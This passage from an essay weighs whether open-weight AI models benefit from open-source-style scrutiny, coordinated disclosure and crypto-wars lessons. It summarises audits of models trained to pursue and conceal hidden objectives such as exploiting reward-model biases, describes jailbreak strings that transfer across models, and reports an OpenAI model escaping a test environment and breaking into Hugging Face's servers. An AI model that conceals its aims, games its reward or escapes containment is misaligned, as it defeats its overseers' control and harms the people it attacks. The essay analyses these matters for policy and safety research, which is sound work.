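Part of this critique applies only to models released without their training data. Pythia and OLMo come with theirs, so outsiders can look for the source of a behaviour, remove the relevant text and, if they have enough computing power, retrain the model. The result would be a fork by any definition. Outsiders could also propose a change to the data rather than to the weights, such as removing 4,000 specific documents, and reviewers could read and check it.

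In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a public collection of images used to train popular image generators contained child sexual abuse material. Outsiders could not have searched a company's private collection in the same way. Nobel and colleagues cite such discoveries as a benefit of open data, because outsiders may catch problems that a company's own staff miss or ignore.

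Even public training data has too few reviewers. The Pile, a public collection of text, takes up about 800 gigabytes, far more than anyone could read, so people search it for things they already suspect. The collection may also reflect choices that outsiders can't inspect, because developers often filter text with other AI models before training, and Nobel and colleagues note that those models may be closed. Publishing data can also do harm, for instance when it includes private medical records.

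An outsider who finds the documents that cause a fault may still be unable to afford the computing power to retrain a large model without them. Nobel and colleagues make a similar point about safety tools, which they consider "an empty gesture" if researchers have nothing to run them on. OpenSSL also lacked money before Heartbleed, but the problem was smaller because a volunteer could repair the software on an ordinary computer.

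Fully open models therefore show that developers can choose to remove the largest obstacle to scrutiny. They don't show that scrutiny works as well for Llama, R1 or gpt-oss, whose developers kept the training data private. Most of the debate has been about these models, and when Zuckerberg invoked the record of open-source software, he was defending a model that outsiders could not rebuild.

### Experiments on what access adds

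Investigators might be much better at finding faults if they have the weights, even without the data. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this kind of claim in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting a fault and asking people to find it.

They started from a weakness in how developers train chatbots. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model gives some answers high scores for odd reasons, the chatbot may learn to produce those answers instead of helping the user. The researchers invented biases of this kind, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents,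 which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the data, studied activations and tried to provoke the model into unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, as a customer of a closed model would, and it did not find the aim.

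The result supports the advocates' view that deeper access helps. But the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone, which is all that most open-weight releases provide. The data was unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the invented preferences outright. The experiment was also small, with four teams and one model, and the teams knew they were looking for something.

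Two studies from 2026 make the value of weights look less certain. *AuditBench* used a collection of models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or promoting themselves, which the models rarely admitted to. It measured how often an AI investigator, given one tool at a time, identified the behaviour. White-box tools examined the model's activations and so required the weights, while black-box tools only exchanged messages with the model.

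White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from invented documents and had then learned from examples not to admit it. They made little difference on models that had learned the behaviour from sample conversations. Even at their best, they did worse than the strongest black-box tools, which made the questioning of the model more systematic.

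This finding counts against the view that investigators mainly need to see inside a model, because an outsider could use many black-box tools on a closed one. But it may reflect the state of the tools as much as the value of having the weights. Researchers have had only a few years to develop methods for interpreting activations, and an AI investigator may use them less well than a specialist would. *AuditBench* also did not test access to the training data, which the three successful teams had in 2025.

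*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain why questioning sometimes works so well. The researchers planted biases in a set of clinical models and had an AI investigator look for them. They also measured how often, when a model gave the biased answer, the reasoning it wrote out beforehand openly used the bias. Black-box investigation was more successful on models that did this more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

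This suggests that an investigator may do better with an open-weight model even if she never inspects the weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes, including its reasoning, whereas OpenAI, for one, has said that it does not show users the raw reasoning of its closed reasoning models. But this benefit disappears if the model doesn't write down its real reasons, which is when the investigator most needs white-box tools to work.

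### The comparison with closed models

Nobel and colleagues describe the limits of open weights without defending closed models. Closed models don't allow pull requests or forks either, and they hide the weights as well as the data. Nobel and colleagues write that when a company tests a closed model internally, fewer people take part, the work is slower and less thorough, and the company often keeps the results to itself. Outsiders then have to take the company's word that the model is safe. In a later article, they move closer to the advocates' position and write that Linus's law applies "with equal force" to open AI, though they add that malicious people can exploit the same transparency.

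Closed models get some outside testing. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers on GPT-4o, and the UK AI Safety Institute tested its o1 model before release. But OpenAI chose the testers and decided what access they had, whereas Freund needed nobody's permission to investigate xz. A researcher who notices something odd about a closed model can keep prompting it, but she needs the company's permission to go much further.

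Advocates of open weights have tended to leave out the conditions under which scrutiny has worked in software. The Mozilla statement doesn't say who would examine the models, who would pay them, or who would fix the problems they found. Zuckerberg's essay cites the good security record of open-source software but doesn't mention the years when OpenSSL had one full-time developer. Publishing weights attracts researchers to famous models, at least for a while, but is less likely to attract them to the thousands of modified versions that people share afterwards, which may have new faults.

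These gaps don't refute the modest claim. Some outsiders do examine open-weight models, and even a few competent researchers can help. They can run tests that a closed service wouldn't permit, and what they learn can improve later models from any developer.

To support his claim that open-weight models are safer, Zuckerberg would have to compare the faults that remain in use in open-weight and closed models, which his essay did not do. Suppose outsiders find twice as many faults in an open-weight model as a company's testers find in a similar closed one. The closed model could still be safer for its users if the company corrects most of the known faults for everyone at once, while deployers of the open-weight model correct only a few.

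## Coordinated disclosure and the problem of patching released weights

Like developers of open-weight models, software developers can't correct every copy of their work at once. They depend on users to install updates, and attackers may learn of a flaw before users do. Security researchers and software companies developed coordinated disclosure to manage the period between a flaw's discovery and its repair. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists "coordinated vulnerability handling" among the practices that made open-source software more secure and that AI now needs. The same post acknowledges that no single developer controls weights after their release. This complicates the comparison, because coordinated disclosure ends with a fix that somebody has to install.

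### From private report to update

Suppose a researcher finds that a library for opening image files will run commands hidden in a specially crafted image. She writes privately to the library's maintainers and explains how to reproduce the problem. They verify the report and decide how urgent it is. They then write and test a fix under an embargo, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. When the fix is ready, they publish it with a description of the flaw, and deployers install it.

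If the maintainers don't reply, or if the flaw affects products from several companies, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the oldest. According to *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, announcing a problem before there is a remedy can give attackers an advantage until one exists, which is why the flaw is kept under embargo. But embargoes leak, and a leak becomes more likely as more people join the discussion and as the embargo goes on.

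### How the deadline came about

Bruce Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* describes a time when researchers sent details of flaws to software companies, which ignored the reports and sometimes threatened to sue. Some researchers then announced that a flaw existed without giving details, and companies dismissed it as "theoretical". Companies started fixing the flaws only when researchers began publishing everything, a practice known as full disclosure. Schneier argues that a flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the company that sold them the software, so the company acts when bad publicity makes inaction expensive.

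Full disclosure also informed attackers. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) reports that Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information anarchy" in October 2001. CERT/CC's disclosure policy, already in force by then, gave a practical reason not to keep unfixed flaws secret. CERT/CC observed that people routinely discovered and disclosed flaws before vendors had a fair chance to fix them.

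A compromise had existed since 2000, when a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote guidelines that told researchers to contact the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish freely, according to CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?*. People came to call this "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC found the word "responsible" too vague, since a researcher might tell the vendor and still not obtain a fix for users, as its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains. In 2010 Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated", hoping to get past what its *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) called an "endless debate". Schneier approved of the compromise but thought it worked only as long as researchers could still threaten to publish.

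Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to make a fix available. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If not, the team publishes on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the vendor has promised a fix by then. Vendors get only seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

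Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, during which many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025 the team had counted 2,131 flaws under its three-month deadline and had published 95 of them without a fix. These are the team's own figures, and its reputation may explain part of the success, since it acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over other people's. But the figures suggest that vendors can usually fix a flaw in three months if they have to.

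### Safe harbour for people who test AI models

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) contrasted the security profession's embargoes with machine-learning researchers' practice of posting an attack online as soon as the paper was ready. It predicted that the two practices would conflict when such a paper described an attack on a widely used product. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed an equivalent disclosure procedure for models, with a public register of flaws based on CVE, the numbered list engineers use to track software flaws. The paper found only two CVE entries concerning machine learning.

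People who test closed models also risk losing access to them. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a tester has to ask it, and the terms of service usually forbid asking. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised.

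The paper proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue testers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Those rules would include reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise such testers' accounts and would offer an appeal to those it suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could vet testers so that companies didn't choose only friendly ones. The legal safe harbour would cover only civil lawsuits, because a company can't grant immunity from prosecution.

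Software companies already made promises like these, which CISA and the US National Security Agency recommend, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. Some AI companies made them too, but mostly for traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

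Longpre and a larger group returned to the subject in March 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard flaw reports, rules of engagement for testers, and a way to send each report to everyone the flaw affects. That July, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended similar measures and described how disclosure centres might work. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to all reports about cyberattacks.

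Neither of Longpre's papers argues for open weights. The first assessed Llama 2 alongside six closed systems, and most of its recommendations concerned the closed ones. But it noted that researchers liked testing Llama models because nobody could suspend their accounts for it. People who download weights therefore already have much of what a technical safe harbour would provide. If the developers of closed models adopted a safe harbour, open weights would lose some of that advantage.

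AI developers had adopted parts of coordinated disclosure by 2026. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, though the authors thought the scope was still unclear. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three let people report anonymously. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

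The survey describes the forms and policies, so it doesn't show how often companies answered reports or fixed the reported problems. It also doesn't cover any forms from Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek. That may only reflect which systems the researchers selected, since in 2024 Meta had a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports.

Some flaws affect models from many companies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that researchers developed on two open-weight models. They used the weights to calculate strings of characters that made a model obey a harmful request when added to the end of it. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Someone who finds an attack like this has to tell every company separately, because companies don't usually pass on the reports they receive. *FLARE-AI* introduced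 a form that can send one report to several companies.

Both sides of the debate over open weights can cite this attack as evidence. Open weights made it easier to develop, which would help criminals, but they also let researchers discover a weakness in closed models, and the developers of those models could then respond.

### Two flaws fixed on day 60

Suppose the researcher reports the flaw in the image library on day 0. On the same day, another researcher reports that an open-weight model will write working ransomware if the user calls it a backup tool. Each developer keeps the report private and publishes a correction on day 60. The researchers follow Project Zero's timetable and publish the details on day 90.

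The library's users want the update because the flaw lets strangers take over their computers. Many install it before day 90, some automatically. Others are slow, and attackers who read the details on day 90 will target them. But the number of vulnerable computers keeps falling, and any user who hears about the problem can fix it.

An extortionist who downloaded the model before day 0 has no reason to switch to the new version released on day 60, which would refuse more of his requests. His old copy still works just as well. When the details of the flaw are published on day 90, he also learns exactly what to type, if he hadn't already worked it out. People who never downloaded the old version can get it from someone who did.

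If the model had been closed, the developer could have fixed it on its own servers on day 60, and the fix would have applied to the extortionist too. He might have found another way to phrase the request, but he could not have gone back to the old version.

Publishing the details may also help attackers more in the case of the model. Project Zero defends its deadline partly by arguing that its reports usually cover only one of several flaws that an attack needs, so attackers still have a lot of work to do. But a sentence that makes a model write ransomware may need no further work. However, an extortionist who knows how to fine-tune the model could have removed its refusals without the report, so publication would mostly help people who can run a model but not modify one.

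### The case against carrying the norm over

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned against this comparison before the dispute over Llama. It was responding to an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

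OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model for generating fake news, and justified publishing it by arguing that defenders need to study attacks. Two master's students at Brown University built their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months.

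Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides were relying on a comparison that might not hold. They proposed asking how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders a lot if an effective fix exists and is easy to spread. By this test, disclosing a software flaw often favors defenders. Developers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves anyway.

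In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Owners had no cheap fix, since they would have had to replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing such flaws was normal in computer security, but it caused trouble in locksmithing because locks are much harder to update than software.

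Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would resemble the lock case more than software vulnerabilities. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but companies would have to monitor calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only its effect on security, not benefits such as scientific progress.

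Seger and colleagues applied this framework to open-weight models. They stressed that a release is irreversible and that model users have different incentives to install updates than software users do. A software patch normally protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes a capability. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art, for example, would prefer the version that still makes it and would have a reason not to report this as a flaw. Fixes may also be incomplete, partly because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough.

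They applied the argument to highly capable models they expected soon, and wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level that would pose the most extreme risks. They also had no data on how many people keep old versions of models, but the part of the argument about misuse hardly depends on such data, since the extortionist has an obvious reason to keep his copy.

### What defenders of the comparison can reply

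One reply is that old software also stays unpatched for years. Seger and colleagues accept this, noting that developers who build on open-source software more often than not fail to install updates. The Log4j flaw, for instance, will probably survive in some systems for a decade. Willis (2025), announcing a change to Project Zero's policy, described how one company can have a fix that another has yet to add to its own product, and how users remain exposed until they install the update. Nobody concludes from these delays that engineers should give up coordinated disclosure.

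Correcting a model's released weights can be worthwhile even if some copies stay uncorrected, but it matters who keeps the old version. After Heartbleed, researchers got more operators to patch their servers by writing to them. Writing to someone who uses a model for extortion would achieve nothing, even though the correction is meant to stop such misuse.

A better answer to the critics is that the embargo helps honest deployers. A software company that offers the model to its programmers doesn't want it writing ransomware for a disgruntled employee. The company has good reason to install the corrected version on day 60, and the embargo protects it in the usual way by keeping the phrase out of circulation until then. The same is true of a bank whose chatbot reveals account details.

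Critics of the comparison gave such cases less attention. Shevlane and Dafoe left accidental harm out of their main analysis, though they said in an appendix that a key remedy would be to fix the technology itself. Seger and colleagues discussed well-meaning deployers, but mainly as people who might spread a model's flaws or fail to install updates. Coordinated disclosure can still help many of these deployers, and they may greatly outnumber the people who misuse a model.

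Updating a model takes companies more work than updating a library because they have to redo any fine-tuning. A company may also be running a copy that somebody else modified and renamed, and not know that a report about the original applies to it. *FLARE-AI* reports that even for closed models, developers said they need to know the version and how the user accessed it, while most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

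Defenders can also strengthen protections outside the model, as CISA recommended for cyberattacks. If the ransomware in the example spreads through a known weakness in an office program, the program's maker can fix the weakness and companies can keep backups that the ransomware can't reach, whether or not the extortionist cooperates.

This suggests a different way to apply coordinated disclosure to misuse. The researcher who found the phrase could report it to both the model's developer and the office program's maker, and the embargo could last until the maker had a fix ready. The disclosure centres in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* could pass on such reports. This approach would work best against attacks on computers. It isn't clear whom the researcher should tell in the case of the fraud that imitated an executive's voice.

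Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Linux Foundation says that when attackers targeted Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face's staff couldn't use closed models to respond and could analyse the attack only because they had open ones. This is a single case, described by an organisation that campaigns for open weights, but it supports the point that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves.

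### Delay and staged release

Advocates who cite coordinated disclosure as a precedent for openness tend to leave out the embargo. A researcher who finds a flaw in an image library keeps it secret for weeks or months, and the profession regards that as good conduct. A model developer might similarly let a limited group test a new model, correct the problems they found, and only then publish the weights. Every downloaded copy would then include the corrections. An extortionist could still try to undo them by fine-tuning, but he would have no earlier version to go back to.

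Developers call this kind of gradual approach staged release. OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in February 2019 and one with 774 million in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, says that the intervals gave the company time to analyse risks and apply what it learned from smaller models to larger ones. The team behind GPT-SW3, a language model for the Nordic languages, first gave the weights to research users whose applications it had checked by hand. It collected reports of flaws during this period and then released the weights openly, according to *GPT-SW3* (2023).

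Seger and colleagues recommended offering each stage through a service that the developer controls. A developer that had to keep adding safeguards between stages would learn that the model was probably unsafe to release openly, since people could remove those safeguards after release. They acknowledged that waiting delays the benefits and may let competitors get ahead.

Staged releases can also fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. LLaMA also leaked while Meta was restricting access to it. Details of an embargoed software flaw can leak too, but the maintainers can still publish a fix.

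The precedent doesn't support withholding weights indefinitely either. Project Zero introduced its 90-day deadline because vendors who could choose their own dates often took too long, and a developer who alone decides when its model is safe enough to release may do the same. But a deadline is harder to set for a model. Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw on day 90 partly to put pressure on the vendor, and users are protected from the flaw once they install the fix. If a developer had to publish weights on day 90 whether or not it had corrected a dangerous behaviour, the people at risk would often be outsiders with no update to install. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that staged release has no standard timetable, and that substantial research into a model's effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

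## The crypto wars as an argument against restricting weights

Staged releases and embargoes depend on developers agreeing to wait. If developers refused, a government could pass a law to stop them from publishing weights. Opponents of such laws argue that the United States tried something similar with encryption. They say criminals and foreign governments got strong encryption anyway, and the controls mostly hurt Americans.

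### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number that anyone who intercepts the message can try to guess. The message is safe if there are too many possible keys to try and the method has no other weakness.

For much of the twentieth century, armies, diplomats and spies were the main users of strong encryption. US law listed it as a munition, along with tanks and missiles, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted it too. American intelligence agencies didn't want foreign targets to use codes the agencies couldn't break, and the FBI feared its wiretaps would become useless.

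In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting files and email, along with its source code. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the call. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could make the chip work normally while sending false data in place of the information police needed to identify the key. Few people bought telephones with the chip, and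 the government abandoned it within a few years.

Software companies had to weaken the encryption in products for foreign customers. From 1992 the government quickly approved some programs for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s, produced one version with 128-bit keys for North America and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

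A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

- 40 bits: 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 128 bits: 2^128, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion keys

A machine that tested a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but would need roughly 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key. Computers were slower in the 1990s, but in August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations.

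The government relaxed the rules in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In January 2000 the department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. It also let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Software companies had complained for years of losing sales to foreign rivals, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had sued over his right to publish encryption code.

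### The comment to NTIA

In its March 2024 comment to NTIA, the Center for Data Innovation said policymakers had come to see encryption controls as "impractical" because limits on lawful distribution did nothing to keep the technology from bad actors. It said policymakers also found the controls "counterproductive" because they kept American users from protecting their data and American companies from building advanced encryption into their products.

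The Center thought restrictions on open-weight models would fail for the same two reasons. The United States could do little about models developed and released abroad, so a determined criminal would download one of those. American companies and researchers could no longer publish and build on open models, some developers might move overseas, and China or other countries would take their place.

The Center added that there are almost always better ways to reduce a risk than to restrict a model. When the bank robber John Dillinger used getaway cars in the 1930s, the government strengthened law enforcement rather than banning cars. The Center wanted regulators to likewise aim AI rules at particular dangerous uses, such as self-driving cars, instead of at the development and sharing of models.

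The car example supports the argument less than it seems to. Governments didn't ban cars, but they did require number plates and driving licences, which make it easier to find people who misuse a car. Nobody can attach a number plate to a copy of a model's weights. The comment also relies almost entirely on PGP to show that controls had no effect on bad actors, and it doesn't discuss how much harder training a large model is than writing an encryption program.

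### Unix and the Clipper chip

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett applied a broader version of the argument to closed models, arguing against attempts to guard them from theft. He listed cryptography among several technologies that people had failed to control, but thought the closest parallel was Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal terms, but people largely ignored the terms and shared copies privately. By about 1995 Linux had become a credible free replacement, and secrecy no longer gave the owners of Unix much of an advantage.

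By Muffett's own dates, however, the attempt to control Unix lasted about 20 years. It lost its purpose mainly because programmers wrote a substitute, which they could do on ordinary computers. AI developers who want a substitute for a closed model have to train one, which takes far more computing power.

*America Should Out-Open China*, published in 2026 by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, compares restrictions on models to the Clipper chip, which would have let the US government tap telephones. Criminals and hostile states were never going to use such a telephone. Only law-abiding people would have accepted the weaker product, leaving them worse protected than their opponents. Coin Center uses the term "friendly fire" for safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers.

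Its main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face that the Linux Foundation also cites. An OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The closed models that the staff tried first refused to process the attacker's commands and code. The staff then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving the company.

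The incident shows how a safeguard can hinder a defender, but the comparison with Clipper is loose because nobody had given the government a key to those models. They refused because their developers had set them up to avoid helping hackers, and a developer can make exceptions for people it trusts. In June 2026, for example, the US government approved the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Such selective access helps only defenders who are already approved when an attack begins.

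Coin Center also makes an argument that doesn't depend on whether a ban on open weights would keep them from criminals. It accepts that open models and strong encryption will inevitably help criminals as well as dissidents, but considers concentrated power more dangerous than a few criminal gangs. It would punish people for what they do with a tool rather than give governments or companies control over everyone's tools. The Center for Data Innovation's claim that restrictions are impractical, by contrast, depends on how they would work in practice.

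### Writing a program and training a model

Cryptographers published the main ideas behind modern public-key encryption in the 1970s, and a good programmer anywhere could turn them into software. In the mid-1990s two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote SSLeay, a free library that provided the same kind of encryption as Netscape's browser, at full strength. OpenSSL, the library later affected by Heartbleed, was based on SSLeay. American opponents of the controls printed a short working encryption program on T-shirts.

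The US government therefore couldn't stop people from copying American programs such as PGP or stop foreigners from writing their own.

Copying published weights is just as hard to stop. But people can't write a substitute for a leading model the way Young and Hudson wrote SSLeay, because most of the work is computation. American and Chinese regulators have both used 10^26 arithmetic operations in training as a mark of the most advanced models. A chip that performed a quadrillion useful operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need almost four months. Few organisations have that many advanced chips or can pay to run them.

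The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. A government that wanted to restrict these models would have to watch a small number of companies, whereas restricting encryption in the 1990s would have required watching every competent programmer. The government could also restrict the chips. Officials in the 1990s had no scarce part to control, because encryption programs ran on ordinary computers that people already had.

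Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, objected that frontier AI, unlike ordinary software, requires enormous investment. Coin Center replied that the internet also needed huge investments in cables, data centres and routers, yet its basic protocols and much of its software stayed open, and companies made money from the services they built on top.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody will pay to train models if everyone can have them for free. It doesn't show that restrictions on weights would be as easy to get around as restrictions on encryption were. Programmers in any country could write software for the internet's published protocols, but they can't recreate a model from a published description without the chips to train it.

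The cost of training therefore weakens the analogy for models that developers haven't yet released. If only five companies could train a particular kind of model and all five kept the weights private and secure, a criminal would have nothing to download. If one published its weights or failed to protect them, the criminal could copy the model without paying to train it. Stopping American companies from publishing weights would accomplish much less if companies elsewhere kept publishing theirs.

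### Models from other countries

In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation predicted that China would fill the gap if the United States restricted open models. By mid-2026 Chinese companies were already the leading suppliers, even though the United States had not restricted publication. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the permissive MIT licence, and evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time. According to the National Law Review, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

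France's Mistral also publishes capable weights, as do several American companies. The best open models still trail the best closed ones by some months, but if the United States banned publishing new weights, people everywhere would still have many strong models to choose from. This supports the claim that one country's controls would not fully contain the technology. It also partly answers the objection that training a model costs far more than writing an encryption program.

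But there are fewer independent sources than the list of countries suggests. The National Law Review points out that developers in the United Arab Emirates built the K2 Think model on Qwen, and that Singapore's main national model also moved to a Qwen base. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, developers in both countries could keep the versions they had but would need another source of improvements.

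On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of advanced models, including their weights. The draft would apply to any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten best on any of several measures, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It would not cover weights that were already public.

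No Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computation needed to reach it. Four had passed the second. ChinaTalk expected the next releases from several other companies to pass it too, and suggested that the exemption for public weights gave developers a reason to publish before the rules became final. Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the public could comment on the draft until November 15, and that the final rules would determine which transfers needed approval.

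If China and the United States both adopted strict rules, only a few companies elsewhere could publish models near the frontier. Encryption controls could not have worked this way, because two programmers in any country that allowed it could write a full-strength encryption program. The argument that restrictions cannot keep weights from spreading therefore depends partly on what the two governments decide. In 2026 the US government was leaning towards more open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* quoted Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open models.

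### Protection and attack

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A drug dealer can use PGP to hide a message from the police, which may let him get away with a crime. But PGP can't break into a hospital's computers or write a thousand different scam emails. Police who can't read his messages can still follow him, question his associates or seize his computer.

Language models can help people protect themselves too, as the staff of Hugging Face found, but they can also do some of the work of an attack. When the Commerce Department issued controls on weights in January 2025, it said advanced models could support powerful cyberattacks and help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons. An official could reasonably have opposed the controls on PGP and still want to keep a model with those abilities off the internet.

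The difference also affects how much harm can result when a restriction is imperfect. Suppose a restriction keeps a tool from nine out of ten criminals who want it. The tenth can keep his own messages secret if the tool is PGP, but he might kill a great many people if it's a model that gives real help with a biological weapon. Some people would conclude that even an imperfect restriction on such a model was worthwhile, while others would say that a restriction that misses the most determined criminal is useless against such a danger.

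The Center for Data Innovation prefers to act closer to the harm. That might mean checking who orders dangerous genetic material to prevent bioweapons, or improving checks at banks to prevent fraud. These measures would be useful whether or not governments restricted weights, and they would also work against people who misuse closed models. But some harms are much easier to intercept than others, and the fact that police learned to work around encryption is weak evidence that good defences exist against each harm a model might help someone cause.

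Nobel and colleagues point out that some proposals to restrict AI have been broader in practice than past proposals to restrict software. American officials considered banning narrow types of code, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open-source software as such. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety certifications that developers of the most advanced open-weight models could not have provided. A model can write letters, translate and analyse medical records as well as help an attacker, so restricting its weights would affect many uses unrelated to the danger. The argument about lawful users is therefore stronger for open weights than it was for encryption.

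### What the controls delayed

People who cite the crypto wars against restrictions usually describe them as a plain defeat for the government. That is largely correct for people who knew about PGP and could use it. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email software, and for much of the 1990s, the standard American products available outside North America had keys that a determined person could break in days.

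American intelligence agencies that wanted to read large amounts of ordinary foreign traffic benefited from every year in which strong encryption was not the default, even if a few careful targets used PGP. The Center for Data Innovation's statement that the controls had no impact on bad actors is therefore too strong, unless "bad actors" means only those careful targets.

The same distinction applies to weights. A restriction would probably not stop a foreign intelligence service, which might train its own model or steal one. It might still keep a capable model away from less capable attackers, such as an impulsive teenager or a small-time fraudster, for a year or two. In that time, software companies could repair some of the flaws that the model would have helped these attackers find. How much the delay would help depends on how well the attackers could manage with the models they already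 had.

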